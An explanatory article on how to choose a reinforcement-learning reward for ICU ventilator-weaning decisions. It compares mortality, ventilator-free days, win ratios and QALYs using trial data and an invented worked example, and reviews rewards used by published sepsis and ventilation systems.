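# Specifying a Reward for Clinical Decisions When Patient Welfare Has Many Parts and People Disagree

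## What is a reward, and what is at stake for a patient on a ventilator?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions. The program receives a number called the reward, either after each decision or once at the end, and training adjusts its choices to make the expected total reward as large as possible. In medicine, the decisions are treatments. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 studies from the previous decade that applied the method to intensive care, 16 of them on drug doses and three on the timing of an intervention.

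One of those timing problems, when to take a patient off a ventilator, shows why a reward is hard to write. Survival matters, and so do days on the machine, infection, comfort and the ability to talk, and a choice that improves one can worsen another. Someone has to decide how much each counts before training starts.

### Life on the machine

A ventilator pushes air, usually with added oxygen, into the lungs. In invasive ventilation, the air flows through a tube that enters the windpipe through the mouth or through an opening in the neck called a tracheostomy. The machine does some or all of the work of breathing while doctors treat the underlying problem, such as pneumonia, sepsis, heart disease or weakness after major surgery. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation* (Prasad, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) cites older estimates that about 40% of intensive care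 patients are on invasive ventilation at any given hour, and that it accounts for 12% of hospital costs in the United States.

Most patients who need a ventilator need it for days. Caldecott, Laffey and colleagues (2026), in *Management and outcomes in women and men weaning from invasive mechanical ventilation*, analysed 4,523 patients from WEAN SAFE, which enrolled people ventilated for at least two days in 481 intensive care units across 50 countries. Among those who began to come off the ventilator, the median time on it was six days for men and seven for women, and a quarter spent 12 days or more.

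The breathing tube hurts and makes people gag, so staff give painkillers and sedatives, which also help keep heart rate and breathing steady. Heavy sedation used to be routine. *Communication difficulties in mechanically ventilated voiceless patients in intensive care units* (Brambilla, Ausili and colleagues, 2025) reports that practice has moved over the past two decades towards light sedation and regular waking, which is associated with earlier removal of the tube. But in the WEAN SAFE data, collected in 2017 and 2018, about 31% of patients were still deeply sedated on the first day they met the criteria for coming off the ventilator, and only a quarter were awake.

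An awake patient with a tube between the vocal cords cannot speak. Brambilla and colleagues interviewed 43 patients, relatives, nurses and doctors in Italy about the consequences. One nurse described three staff members spending about 40 minutes trying to understand a patient who kept mouthing *zucchero*, the Italian word for sugar, because he wanted to hear songs by the singer Zucchero. Another patient woke from a coma, could not see her husband and feared he had died, but had no way to ask. Letter boards help some people, but a patient quoted in *Being a patient in the intensive care unit* found her arms too heavy to point at the letters.

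Such aids may go unused. Momennasab, Shaker Ardakani and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Nurses' Communication with Mechanically Ventilated Patients*, watched 175 exchanges in an Iranian heart surgery unit. Patients started three-quarters of them, nearly always by gesture or stare, and nobody used a word or picture board. Half the exchanges concerned physical needs and about 1% concerned feelings. The study was small and covered only one unit, but it suggests that little of what a silent patient wants may reach the medical record, which an algorithm would have to learn from.

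### Too late and too early

Weaning is the gradual reduction of the ventilator's support until the patient can breathe alone. WEAN SAFE counted patients as eligible once they needed only moderate oxygen and pressure from the machine, little or no medication to hold up their blood pressure, and no paralysing drugs. The usual next step is a spontaneous breathing trial, a short period in which the patient breathes with minimal help. If it goes well, the team takes the tube out (extubation). If breathing then fails, the team has to put it back (reintubation).

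The harms of delay in taking a patient off the ventilator grow with each day. Prasad and colleagues list delirium, drug dependence, pneumonia and higher mortality among the harms associated with prolonged ventilation and the accompanying sedation. Ventilator-associated pneumonia is a lung infection that develops in a patient on a ventilator. *Perpetual observational study of the clinical and microbiological epidemiology of ventilator-associated pneumonia* (Jackson, Hernandez Padilla and colleagues, 2026) followed 3,446 patients in 25 European units between 2022 and 2024. Pneumonia developed in 17.1% of them, at a rate of 18.6 cases per 1,000 days of ventilation. The share ranged from 7.6% in Croatia to 29.6% in Romania. *Epidemiology and Outcomes of Ventilator-Associated Pneumonia in Saudi Arabian Intensive Care Units* reports a pooled rate of 8.5 per 1,000 days, with wide variation between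 studies.

Part of that spread may come from how people define pneumonia. In the European study, 105 of the 610 patients whose own doctors diagnosed pneumonia did not meet the formal criteria. A reward that subtracts points for pneumonia therefore depends on whose diagnosis goes into the data.

The harm caused by the infection itself is also uncertain. In the European units, 34.2% of patients with pneumonia died in intensive care, compared with 29.3% of those without it. Patients with pneumonia spent a median of 17 days on the ventilator, compared with 7 for the others. But longer ventilation is both a cause and an effect of pneumonia, because it gives an infection more time to develop and an infection makes weaning harder. Jackson and colleagues cite earlier estimates of the mortality attributable to the pneumonia ranging from 0 to 27%.

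Removing the breathing tube too soon can also harm the patient. According to the review *Bridging the Gap*, extubation fails in 10–20% of patients who meet all the weaning criteria and pass a breathing trial, and 20–50% of those in whom it fails die. Some of them would have died anyway, but the review cites evidence that failure is associated with lower survival regardless of the severity of the underlying illness. Depending on the study, a reintubation counts as a failure if it happens within 48 hours, 72 hours or seven days. The choice affects the reward, because a program that loses points only for reintubations in the first 48 hours isn't penalized for one at hour 50.

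A patient who passes the breathing trial can still fail extubation. *Machine learning deems low-risk extubation failure as high in 18.7%* (Hornick, 2026) reports conference data in which a model rated 18.7% of extubated adults as high-risk even though they had met the traditional low-risk criteria. This figure is a prediction, not a count of failures, but it is consistent with the 10–20% of patients who fail after passing the trial. Doctors know about this risk, and Prasad and colleagues describe them as often conservative in judging a patient ready.

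### The decision in the language of reinforcement learning

The *state* is the description of the patient the program receives at a given moment. In the system Prasad and colleagues built, it had 32 items, including age, vital signs, ventilator settings, level of consciousness and the number of intubations so far. A state never describes the patient completely. They note that charts may not show whether muscle weakness leaves someone unable to protect the airway, which a doctor would want to know before removing the breathing tube.

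An *action* is a treatment choice. Every ten minutes, their program chose whether the patient should be on or off the ventilator and which of four levels of sedation to use, for a total of eight possible actions. The patient then moves to a new state, partly by chance. Liu and colleagues compare the probabilities of these moves to a prognosis. They compare a *policy*, the rule that maps each state to an action, to a clinical protocol, though one that can use far more detail about the individual.

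The *reward* is a number given after each move. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a course of treatment, and the *expected return* is the average return over all the ways the course might go, weighted by their probabilities. Training is meant to maximise the expected return. Suppose the reward is −1 for each day on the ventilator, which is deliberately crude. If the team extubates a patient today, with an 80% chance that the tube stays out and a 20% chance that it goes back in for five days, the return is 0 in the first case and −5 in the second. The expected return is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1. If the patient dies an hour after extubation, the return is 0, the highest possible, because this reward doesn't count death.

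Most systems also *discount*, so that later rewards count for less. The return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step from now, and so on, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The clinicians' guide *ABC'S of AI* explains that values near 1 favour long-term results such as survival, while values near 0 favour quick physiological improvement. With one step per day and γ = 0.99, a death 28 days away counts about 75% as much as a death today. With γ = 0.9 it counts about 5% as much. The effect also depends on the length of a step. If γ is 0.99 but each step lasts ten minutes, an outcome only one day away counts about 24% as much as an immediate one. Choosing the discount factor therefore also means choosing how much a patient's later life counts against the next few hours.

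### Learning from old records

In hospitals, programs usually learn offline, from records of what clinicians did and what happened next. They can't learn by trial and error, as board-game programs do, because extubating patients at random would leave some unable to breathe. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the main danger of offline learning, overconfidence about situations that rarely appear in the records. If a handful of patients did well on very high airway pressures, the program may recommend such pressures widely and injure patients' lungs.

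The records also don't show what would have happened under a different decision. If a patient came off the ventilator successfully on Thursday, we know that the patient was ready by Thursday, but not whether removing it on Tuesday would have worked.

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how a new policy would have performed, without using it on anyone. Importance sampling, one family of methods, does this by reweighting the patients in the records. If doctors extubated a quarter of the patients in some state and the new policy would extubate all of them, each extubated patient counts four times and the others count zero. These weights multiply over a course of treatment. The method is sound in principle if the records cover every choice the policy would make, but the number of usable patients falls quickly as decisions accumulate. If the policy and the doctors agree on 80% of decisions,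 independently each time, they agree on all of the first ten decisions for only about 11% of patients.

The effective sample size is the amount of usable evidence that remains. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, found that for one sepsis policy, a cohort of 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of a few dozen. The problem persists in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, where Lee et al. (2026) tested a policy on 500 patients and report an effective sample size of 1.9, with one patient accounting for two-thirds of the total weight.

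The main alternative, which Lee et al. also used, is fitted Q-evaluation. It builds a statistical model of the return that follows each action in each state, then uses the model's predictions for the actions the new policy would choose. This uses data from all the patients, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the model.

Neither approach removes confounding, the distortion caused by doctors treating sicker patients differently. Gottesman and colleagues note that severely ill sepsis patients may receive fluids earlier than others and still die more often, which can make early fluids look harmful. With ventilators, confounding could easily have the opposite effect. Doctors extubate patients who look strong earlier, partly for reasons the chart omits, so early extubation may seem safer in the records than it would be for the next patient.

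The reward can be distorted in the same way. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies for choosing clot-preventing drugs on the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients. The reward was based mainly on disability after three months, with a penalty for early worsening. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated the learned policy's advantage over the doctors at 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). But disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. When Rhee subtracted the part of the reward that the patient's initial condition predicted, the advantage fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain.

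In a recent study, VentPilot, a system from Seoul National University Hospital and three American institutions, learned from records to recommend ventilator settings. Patients whose care resembled its advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days (days alive and off the machine) in one hospital's data and 3.1 more in another's. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) points out that no patient had been assigned to care guided by the system. The difference may have arisen simply because patients who were easier to treat received care closer to its advice.

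Off-policy evaluation still has uses. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that retrospective work can identify promising patterns of treatment and rule out policies with too little support in the data before any patient is exposed to them. Gottesman and colleagues expect off-policy evaluation to be most reliable for refinements of existing practice. But it cannot show whether the reward is a good one. It estimates how much reward a policy would collect, so if the reward ignores speech, the estimate includes no penalty for keeping patients unable to speak for an extra week.

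### An invented choice

In an invented example that later sections return to, 100 similar patients are a few days into ventilation and have barely passed a breathing trial. The team can extubate them today or wait two days. Days are counted from the first intubation, and only deaths within 28 days are included.

| Per 100 patients (invented figures) | Extubate today | Wait two days |
|---|---|---|
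| Deaths | 21 | 20 |
| Reintubations | 18 | 10 |
| Pneumonias | 6 | 9 |
| Average ventilated days, survivors | 4 | 6 |
| Days able to speak, of the first 10, survivors | 6 | 4 |

The numbers are made up but plausible. Both reintubation figures lie within the 10–20% that *Bridging the Gap* reports, and 22–23% of the weaning patients in WEAN SAFE died in hospital. Keeping 100 patients on the ventilator two days longer adds 200 ventilator-days, which would mean roughly four extra pneumonias at the European rate and two at the Saudi rate, compared with three in the example.

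We assume here that the figures are known exactly. Real ones would have wide margins of error, and a difference of one death in 100 would be very hard to establish. The assumption lets us separate predicting what will happen from deciding what matters, two problems that usually arise together. Even with exact predictions, a reward still has to put a number on one death, eight reintubations, three pneumonias and two days of speech.

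### Who has a stake

The patient has the most to gain or lose, and often cannot say what they want. Relatives may have to speak for the patient, and they also have something at stake. One family member in the Italian interviews said he felt unable to do anything for the patient, a feeling that was new to him. Doctors decide when to remove the tube and are responsible if it has to go back in. Nurses manage the sedation and infection precautions, and spend the most time trying to read patients' lips. One nurse told Brambilla and colleagues that the burden of not being able to help was "suffocating".

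The decision can also affect other patients. In the invented example, waiting adds about 160 days of ventilator use among the survivors, and when the unit is full, someone else may wait for a bed on those days. Zhao notes more generally that patients in a health system share its capacity, so one person's care can delay another's.

Pneumonia also harms people other than the patient who has it, because doctors treat it with antibiotics, and heavy use of antibiotics favours resistant bacteria, which then infect other patients. In the European study, about a fifth of the tested samples of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of the disease, resisted the antibiotic ceftazidime, and 17% resisted carbapenems, drugs that doctors often hold in reserve. The three additional pneumonias in the example mainly harm three patients, but a small part of the harm falls on people who may not be ill yet.

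## What does a combined outcome score assume?

The weights in a reward matter when a treatment helps with one outcome and not with another. If every treatment that saved lives also shortened ventilation, prevented pneumonia and let patients speak sooner, any positive weights would favour the same choice. Randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, show that treatments often improve one outcome without improving another.

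### Outcomes that move apart

TracMan, a British trial, compared early tracheostomy (within four days of admission) with late tracheostomy in ventilated patients. *Effect of early vs late tracheostomy placement on survival* (2013) reports that the trial ran in 72 critical care units between 2004 and 2011. According to The Bottom Line, a website that summarises intensive care trials, 30.8% of the early group and 31.5% of the late group died within 30 days, a difference that chance could easily explain. But survivors in the early group spent a median of 5 days on sedatives, compared with 8 in the late group. Critical Care Reviews reports that the early group averaged 13.6 days of breathing support and the late group 15.2 (p = 0.06).

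A reward that counted only deaths would rate the two policies about equal, and one that counted days under sedation would favour early surgery. If the reward also subtracted points for an operation, it might not favour early surgery. Doctors in the trial were poor at predicting who would need long ventilation, so operating early means operating on some patients who would soon have come off the ventilator without surgery. The best timing is still in dispute. *Effect of tracheotomy timing on patients receiving mechanical ventilation* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 21 randomised trials, found that early surgery shortens ventilation, but *Early Versus Late Tracheostomy* (Mostberger, Glisic and colleagues, 2026) describes the published reviews as conflicting.

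Mortality and time on the ventilator also did not improve together in trials of sedation and early mobilisation. *Alternative approaches to analyzing ventilator-free days, mortality and duration of ventilation* (Serpa, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed two of these trials. SPICE III compared the sedative dexmedetomidine with usual care. In each group 24% of patients died, but survivors given the drug averaged about half a day less on the ventilator. TEAM tested early mobilisation, which combines lighter sedation with daily physiotherapy. Survivors in the mobilisation group came off the ventilator after a median of 5 days, compared with 6 under usual care, but 16% of the group died within 28 days, compared with 11% under usual care.

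The largest gaps are in trials of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure in which fluid fills the air sacs. The table gives figures for four of these trials, taken from *Challenges and limitations of using ventilator-free days as an outcome* (Bruhn, Kattan and Cavalcanti, 2024).

| Trial | Treatment and comparison | Deaths by day 28 (%) | Days on the ventilator, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
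| ARMA | Small v large breaths | 24 v 34 | 8.9 v 8.6 |
| PROSEVA | Lying face down v on the back | 16 v 32.8 | 17 v 19 |
| ART | Forcing open collapsed lung v lower pressure | 55.3 v 49.3 | 16.7 v 15.7 |
| OSCILLATE | Very fast, tiny breaths v ordinary ventilation | 40 v 29 | 11 v 10 |

In all four, the treatment clearly raised or lowered the death rate but had no clear effect on ventilation time. It is harder to establish that a treatment improved one outcome and worsened the other. Bruhn and colleagues count ARMA as an example, with fewer deaths and longer ventilation, but the 0.3-day difference in ventilation time is well within chance. They also cite LaSRS, a steroid trial, as pointing towards shorter ventilation and more deaths.

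The average time to weaning among survivors can also mislead. A treatment that saves very ill patients adds survivors who take a long time to wean, so it can raise the average without delaying anyone's weaning.

### How many reintubations are too many?

A unit could bring its reintubation rate close to zero by leaving every breathing tube in until nobody doubted that the patient was ready to have it removed, but some of those patients would have been ready days earlier. Intensive care doctors compare this to surgery for appendicitis, where a surgeon who never removes a healthy appendix is probably missing diseased ones. A very low reintubation rate is therefore a warning sign too, and doctors disagree about what the best rate is.

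*A quality improvement project to analyse the impact of an extubation checklist* (Jenkinson, Lau and colleagues, 2023) found that 23.3% of extubations failed in a London unit and compared this with a recommended rate of 5–10%. Yet the protocol *Effect of lung volume preservation during spontaneous breathing trial on successful extubation* reports that the usual rate is 10–20% and has not changed in 15 years. Either most units extubate too early or the recommended range is too strict.

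In *Physiotherapist prediction of extubation outcome in the adult intensive care unit*, extubation failed in 29% of patients. If a physiotherapist's high-risk rating had ruled out extubation, 18 of the extubated patients would have kept the tube or had a tracheostomy. This stricter rule would have lowered the failure rate, but it would also have kept some of the 18 on the ventilator when they could breathe without it. The study recommends using the rating to prompt planning, not to rule out extubation.

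A target reintubation rate implies an exchange rate between reintubations and days of ventilation, though nobody states it. In the invented example, waiting two days cuts reintubations from 18 to 10 per 100 patients and adds about 160 days of ventilation among the survivors, or about 20 days for each reintubation avoided. Leaving the other outcomes aside, someone should wait if they think a reintubation is worse than 20 extra days on the ventilator, and extubate today if they think it is less bad. A unit that aims for a rate of 5–10% will wait without having made that comparison.

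### Ventilator-free days

Intensive care researchers needed one number long before anyone wanted to train an algorithm, because a trial normally has one main outcome. Their most common answer is ventilator-free days, which Renard Triché, Futier and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size estimation in clinical trials using ventilator-free days*, trace to 1994. For a 28-day period:

- ventilator-free days = 28 − x, if the patient comes off the ventilator after x days and is alive on day 28;
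- ventilator-free days = 0, if the patient dies within 28 days or is still on the ventilator on day 28.

A patient who comes off the ventilator on day 10 and survives scores 18. A patient who dies scores zero, so the score accounts for deaths, which the crude reward of −1 per ventilated day ignored.

The other attraction is statistical power, the probability that a trial detects a real difference. Deaths in intensive care have become rarer, so a trial that counts only deaths needs more patients. A score that also counts days off the ventilator can detect an effect with fewer patients. Serpa and colleagues simulated trials with 300 patients per group. When a treatment cut deaths only from 16% to 15% but cut survivors' ventilation from 8 days to 5, a test on deaths alone found a difference in 5% of trials, no more often than if the treatment had done nothing. A standard test on ventilator-free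 days found a difference in 97% of trials.

Trials differ in how they count ventilator-free days when a patient goes back on the ventilator. Renard Triché and colleagues reviewed 26 trials that used ventilator-free days as their main outcome. Of these, 35% restarted the count from the last extubation, 27% added up the separate periods off the ventilator, and the rest did not specify a rule. Suppose a patient comes off on day 4, goes back on day 6 and comes off for good on day 12. Over 28 days, the restarting rule gives 16 ventilator-free days and the adding rule gives 18, so restarting penalises the failed extubation more.

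Authors also differ on how to score deaths. *Design aspects of COVID‐19 treatment trials* gives a score of zero to patients who die while on the ventilator. Read literally, that rule gives 24 points to a patient who comes off the ventilator on day 4 and dies on day 10. This may just be loose wording in a trial, but an algorithm rewarded this way could gain points by extubating dying patients.

### What the score hides

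Ventilator-free days give death and 28 days of ventilation the same score, zero. Bruhn and colleagues object that patients, relatives and clinicians value the two very differently. *Re-analysis of ventilator-free days (VFD) in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) studies* (Verghis, McDowell and colleagues, 2023) reanalyses HARP-2, a trial of the cholesterol drug simvastatin in 537 patients. Of the 187 patients who scored zero, 132 had died and 55 were alive but not yet breathing unassisted.

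Opposite effects can also cancel out in a combined score. *Ventilator-Free Day Outcomes Can Be Misleading* calculates that a median of 10 ventilator-free days fits both a group in which 10% died and survivors spent a median of 14 days on the ventilator, and a group in which 40% died and survivors spent a median of 5. In one scenario, Serpa and colleagues simulated a treatment that cut deaths from 20% to 15% but lengthened survivors' ventilation from 5 days to 6.5. The average score works out at about 18.4 with or without the treatment, and a t-test, which compares averages, found a difference in only 5% of the simulated trials.

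The scores are also badly skewed. In HARP-2 they bunched at 0 and around 25, and hardly any patients scored near the average of 12.0. Verghis and colleagues therefore analysed separately whether patients scored above zero and how high those patients scored. Patients on simvastatin had 48% higher odds of scoring above zero (p = 0.032), but those who did scored slightly lower than the other patients above zero. Comparing averages had shown no clear difference (p = 0.20). The split analysis separates two effects that the average combines, but it was exploratory, so it does not establish that the drug works.

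For trials, skew is mainly a problem of choosing the right test, and the choice can change the result. When Serpa and colleagues compared medians in the SPICE III data, they found that dexmedetomidine added at least one ventilator-free day (p = 0.001 or lower, depending on the algorithm). Several other methods applied to the same patients showed no statistically significant difference.

The problem is worse for a reward, because training maximises an average. If every patient on one ward survives and comes off the ventilator after 16 days, while on another ward half die and the other half come off after 4, both wards average 12 ventilator-free days. An algorithm trained on this score, as some have been, would treat the two results as equally good.

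Some outcomes barely affect the score. *Safety of changes in the use of noninvasive ventilation* followed 290 patients in a surgical unit that changed how it supported their breathing after extubation. Reintubations within 48 hours fell from 11.0% to 3.7%, but the median number of ventilator-free days was 24 both before and after the change. The study compared two periods, so something else may have caused the fall, but a reward based on the median would not reflect it. The formula also leaves out speech, pain and fear, except to the extent that they vary with the number of days on the ventilator.

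### The defenders' reply

Schoenfeld and Bernard (2002), who developed the measure, warned in *Statistical evaluation of ventilator-free days as an efficacy measure in clinical trials* against using it while ignoring mortality. They defend it because it allows smaller trials if a treatment improves both survival and ventilation time. They also argue that a treatment that raised mortality would be unlikely to produce a statistically significant gain in ventilator-free days, especially if the trial also had to show at least nominally fewer deaths. Bruhn and colleagues similarly accept the score when there is good reason to expect shorter ventilation and either fewer deaths or no change in mortality.

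The argument works well against treatments that kill many people but is weaker against small increases in mortality. In the invented example, extubating today gains 1.36 ventilator-free days per patient, as calculated below, but causes one more death per 100. With a standard deviation of 10 days, the typical figure in the trials that Renard Triché and colleagues reviewed, a trial would need about 850 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gain, and more than 25,000 per group for the same chance of detecting the extra death. Requiring nominally fewer deaths helps only partly, because in a trial with 850 per group, the early group would have a lower death rate by chance about three times in ten.

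An algorithm picks the option with the higher expected reward, however small the difference and whether or not it is statistically significant. If a safeguard depends on how researchers interpret a trial, it is lost when the same score becomes a reward, unless someone builds it in.

### Scoring the invented choice

If the team extubates today, 79 of 100 patients survive to day 28. If it waits, 80 survive, so waiting is better on survival alone.

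Survivors' average ventilator-free days are 28 minus their average days on the machine, counting any after a reintubation. Survivors average 28 − 4 = 24 with extubation today and 28 − 6 = 22 with waiting. Everyone who dies scores zero.

- Extubate today: (79 × 24 + 21 × 0) / 100 = 18.96
- Wait two days: (80 × 22 + 20 × 0) / 100 = 17.60

On this score, with the same forecasts as before, extubating today is better by 1.36 days per patient.

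Suppose a death scores d instead of zero. The average becomes 18.96 + 0.21d for extubating today and 17.60 + 0.20d for waiting. These are equal when 1.36 + 0.01d = 0, which gives d = −136. Extubating today has the higher average if a death scores above −136, and waiting does if it scores below that.

Extubating today spares 79 survivors two ventilated days each, 158 days in all, but one more patient dies, who would have survived and scored 22 under waiting. For the two choices to balance, the death must carry a penalty of 136 days on top of the lost 22. With death scored at zero, one life counts for as much as two fewer ventilated days for 11 people. Few doctors would accept that rate if someone stated it to them, but the standard formula implies it here.

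The choice looks less stark from the side of each patient, who would be accepting one extra percentage point of risk of dying within 28 days in return for about two fewer days on the machine. Reasonable people might disagree about whether to accept, and a later section covers what patients say about such trades.

The length of the window also determines how much a death counts. Verghis and colleagues note that survival weighs more in a comparison of averages over 60 days than over 28, because each survivor collects more days. Suppose that nobody in the example dies or returns to the ventilator after day 28. Extubating today still scores higher over 60 days, 44.24 to 43.20, but waiting scores higher over 180 days, 139.20 to 139.04. The preferred option changes at 164 days. Most trials use 28 days by convention, and a team that copied this window into a reward would also be adopting the value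 it places on survival.

Scoring death slightly below long ventilation doesn't change much. *Exploration of alive-and-ventilator free days as an outcome measure for clinical trials* (Moskowitz, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that some recent trials score a death as −1. In the example, this gives 18.75 for extubating today and 17.40 for waiting. It also notes that statistical tests based only on the order of the scores give the same result whether the worst outcome gets −1, −50 or −1,000, so trial statisticians using these tests can leave the number open. The number does matter when training averages the reward. In the example, −50 leads to extubation today and −1,000 leads to waiting.

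### Ranking outcomes instead of adding them

An analysis can avoid adding deaths to days by comparing patients in pairs, one outcome at a time. *Use of the Win Ratio Analysis in Critical Care Trials* recommends this approach, with the outcomes ranked by importance and death at the top. Barnhart (2026), in *Weighted Composite Endpoints Approach*, sets out the steps. The analysis compares a patient from one group with a patient from the other on the most important outcome, and the one who did better wins the pair for their group. If they did equally well, the comparison moves to the next outcome, and the pair is a tie if they are equal on every outcome. The win ratio is the treatment group's wins divided by its losses, so a ratio above 1 favours the treatment.

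Suppose that groups A and B have three patients each. In group A, one dies, one comes off the ventilator after 3 days and one after 5. In group B, one dies, one comes off after 4 days and one after 7. Pairing each patient in group A with each patient in group B gives nine pairs.

| | B: died | B: 4 days | B: 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: died** | tie | loss | loss |
| **A: 3 days** | win | win | win |
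| **A: 5 days** | win | loss | win |

Group A has five wins, three losses and a tie, so its win ratio is 5/3, or about 1.67.

The invented choice gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. Extubating today wins 79 × 20 = 1,580 of them because only its patient survives, and loses 21 × 80 = 1,680 because only the other patient does. Both patients die in 420 pairs. Both survive in the remaining 6,320, where the patient with fewer days on the ventilator wins. If every survivor took exactly the average time, extubating today would win all 6,320, for a win ratio of 7,900/1,680, or 4.7. Real patients vary, but extubating today needs to win only about 51% of these pairs to have more wins than losses overall. The win ratio would therefore very probably favor extubating today, even though more patients die with that option and the method is designed to put death first.

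This happens because the comparison within each pair starts with death, and most pairs contain no death. In the TEAM trial, mortality was five percentage points higher with early mobilisation, but both patients survived in about three-quarters of the pairs. Serpa and colleagues calculated a win ratio of 0.96 (uncertainty range 0.80 to 1.14), which is close to a draw.

Ranking also ignores the size of a difference. If extubating today got every survivor off the ventilator one hour sooner instead of two days sooner, the win ratio would still be 4.7. But waiting would then score better on ventilator-free days, because an hour each for 79 people adds up to little more than three days.

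Serpa and colleagues describe another method that puts death first, this time for whole groups. If more patients die under the new treatment, even by a margin that chance could explain, the comparison stops and the treatment fails. The method compares ventilation time only if deaths are lower. Serpa and colleagues did not calculate a result for TEAM this way because deaths were higher in the mobilisation group. In effect, no number of ventilated days can make up for one death. In the invented example, the method favours waiting, 20 deaths to 21, and would still do so if waiting kept the 80 survivors on the machine for another three weeks.

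Both methods use the same ranking of outcomes but recommend opposite choices. To use either, someone has to decide how to order the outcomes, whether to apply that order to pairs of patients or to whole groups, and whether a small difference in deaths should override a large difference in something else. Barnhart proposes going back to weighted scores, whose weights are at least explicit.

### Quality-adjusted life years

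Health economists use a more ambitious score, the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. They multiply the time a person spends in each state of health by a number for how good that state is, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead, and add up the results. Ten years at 0.7 make 7 QALYs. The quality numbers usually come from surveys in which members of the public say, for instance, how many years of life they would give up to avoid a condition. Some states get numbers below zero because respondents considered them worse than death.

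A QALY reward would also count life after day 28. Suppose, for illustration, that a day on the ventilator is worth 0.2 and a day off it 0.7. Extubating today gives 79 survivors two more days each off the ventilator, a gain of 79 × 2 × 0.5 = 79 quality-adjusted days, or about 0.22 QALYs. If the extra survivor under waiting lives five more years at 0.7, that adds 3.5 QALYs, about 16 times as much. Waiting scores higher unless that person would die within about four months or live in a state close to or worse than death.

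QALYs also count disability, which ventilator-free days ignore, and this can reverse the answer again. If two more days on the ventilator weakened each of the 80 survivors enough to lower their quality of life by 0.01 for five years, the loss would be 4 QALYs, more than the extra life added. Such a small difference would be hard to detect in an intensive care trial, so a QALY reward could depend almost entirely on an effect that nobody has measured.

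The intensive care stay barely affects the total. A week is about 0.019 of a year, so even a week as bad as being dead loses less than 0.02 QALYs compared with full health. Two days without speech, at a loss of 0.3 per day, lose less than 0.002. Under such a reward, a tiny improvement in survival would outweigh almost any amount of fear and discomfort on the ventilator. This makes the reward a poor guide to sedation or communication, which mostly affect the stay, though one could argue that the weighting is right because the stay is short and life afterwards is long.

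Outcomes are also hard to measure. A heavily sedated patient cannot fill in a questionnaire, so a relative or nurse has to guess, or the patient has to remember weeks later. The widely used EQ-5D questionnaire covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, but not the ability to communicate. The man who spent 40 minutes mouthing the name of a singer would register, if at all, as anxious or unable to do his usual activities.

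A score between the two would keep the short window of free days but let some days count for more than others. Auriemma, Butt and colleagues worked on such a measure in *Measuring Quality-Weighted Hospital-Free-Days in Acute Respiratory Failure*. They used a Delphi study, which questions a panel in repeated rounds to see where its members agree. Quality weights could give a day at home a different score from a day in a nursing facility, but they don't determine how to score a death.

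QALYs weigh each death by the healthy time the person loses. A death at 30 therefore normally counts as a much greater loss than a death at 80, and the death of someone with a lasting disability counts as a smaller loss than that of someone the same age in full health. Many people accept the weighting by age, at least for some decisions, but disability advocates have long objected to the weighting by disability. An algorithm trained on QALYs would apply both at the bedside. For two patients with the same 28-day forecast, it could recommend waiting to extubate the younger one, to gain the extra percentage point of survival, and extubating the older one today.

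## Which rewards have researchers used, and how much does the advice depend on them?

Most published treatment algorithms use rewards simpler than a QALY. Some early ones counted only survival. Later ones added vital signs, time on the ventilator or failed extubations, partly because these matter and partly because a program learns more easily from frequent rewards than from a single one at the end.

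### Rewards before 2025

The best-known early system is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained on hospital records. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. As *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) explains, it sorts patients into 750 states and in each one picks whichever of 25 treatments has the highest estimated value. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) gives the reward:

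- +100 if the patient is alive 90 days after the onset of sepsis;
- −100 if the patient dies.

If p is the probability of death, the expected return before discounting is 100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p, so the policy with the fewest expected deaths always scores highest. Other sepsis researchers used +15 and −15, which gives 15 − 30p and ranks policies in the same order. The size of these numbers matters only when the reward also includes something other than survival. With the ±100 reward and the 28-day deaths in the invented example, extubating today scores 58 and waiting scores 60. Waiting would still score higher even if it kept every survivor on the ventilator for another month.

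A reward this simple is hard to get wrong, but it comes only once per patient. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* notes that this makes learning less efficient and off-policy estimates noisier. Some teams therefore added rewards during treatment. One team subtracted points whenever a patient's predicted risk of death rose. But such a prediction assumes the patient will keep receiving the doctors' usual care, which the new policy would change.

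Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combined survival with a severity score. Their system, DeepVent, chooses three ventilator settings every four hours for the first 72 hours. The last step earns +1 if the patient is alive at 90 days and −1 if not. Every earlier step earns

(A_next − A_now) / (A_max − A_min),

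where A is a modified APACHE II score, which adds up how far a patient's vital signs and blood tests are from normal. A higher score means a sicker patient, so the printed formula gives points for getting worse. Kondrup and colleagues describe the reward as encouraging improvement, so this is probably a misprint, but a program trained on the formula as printed would earn points as its patients deteriorated.

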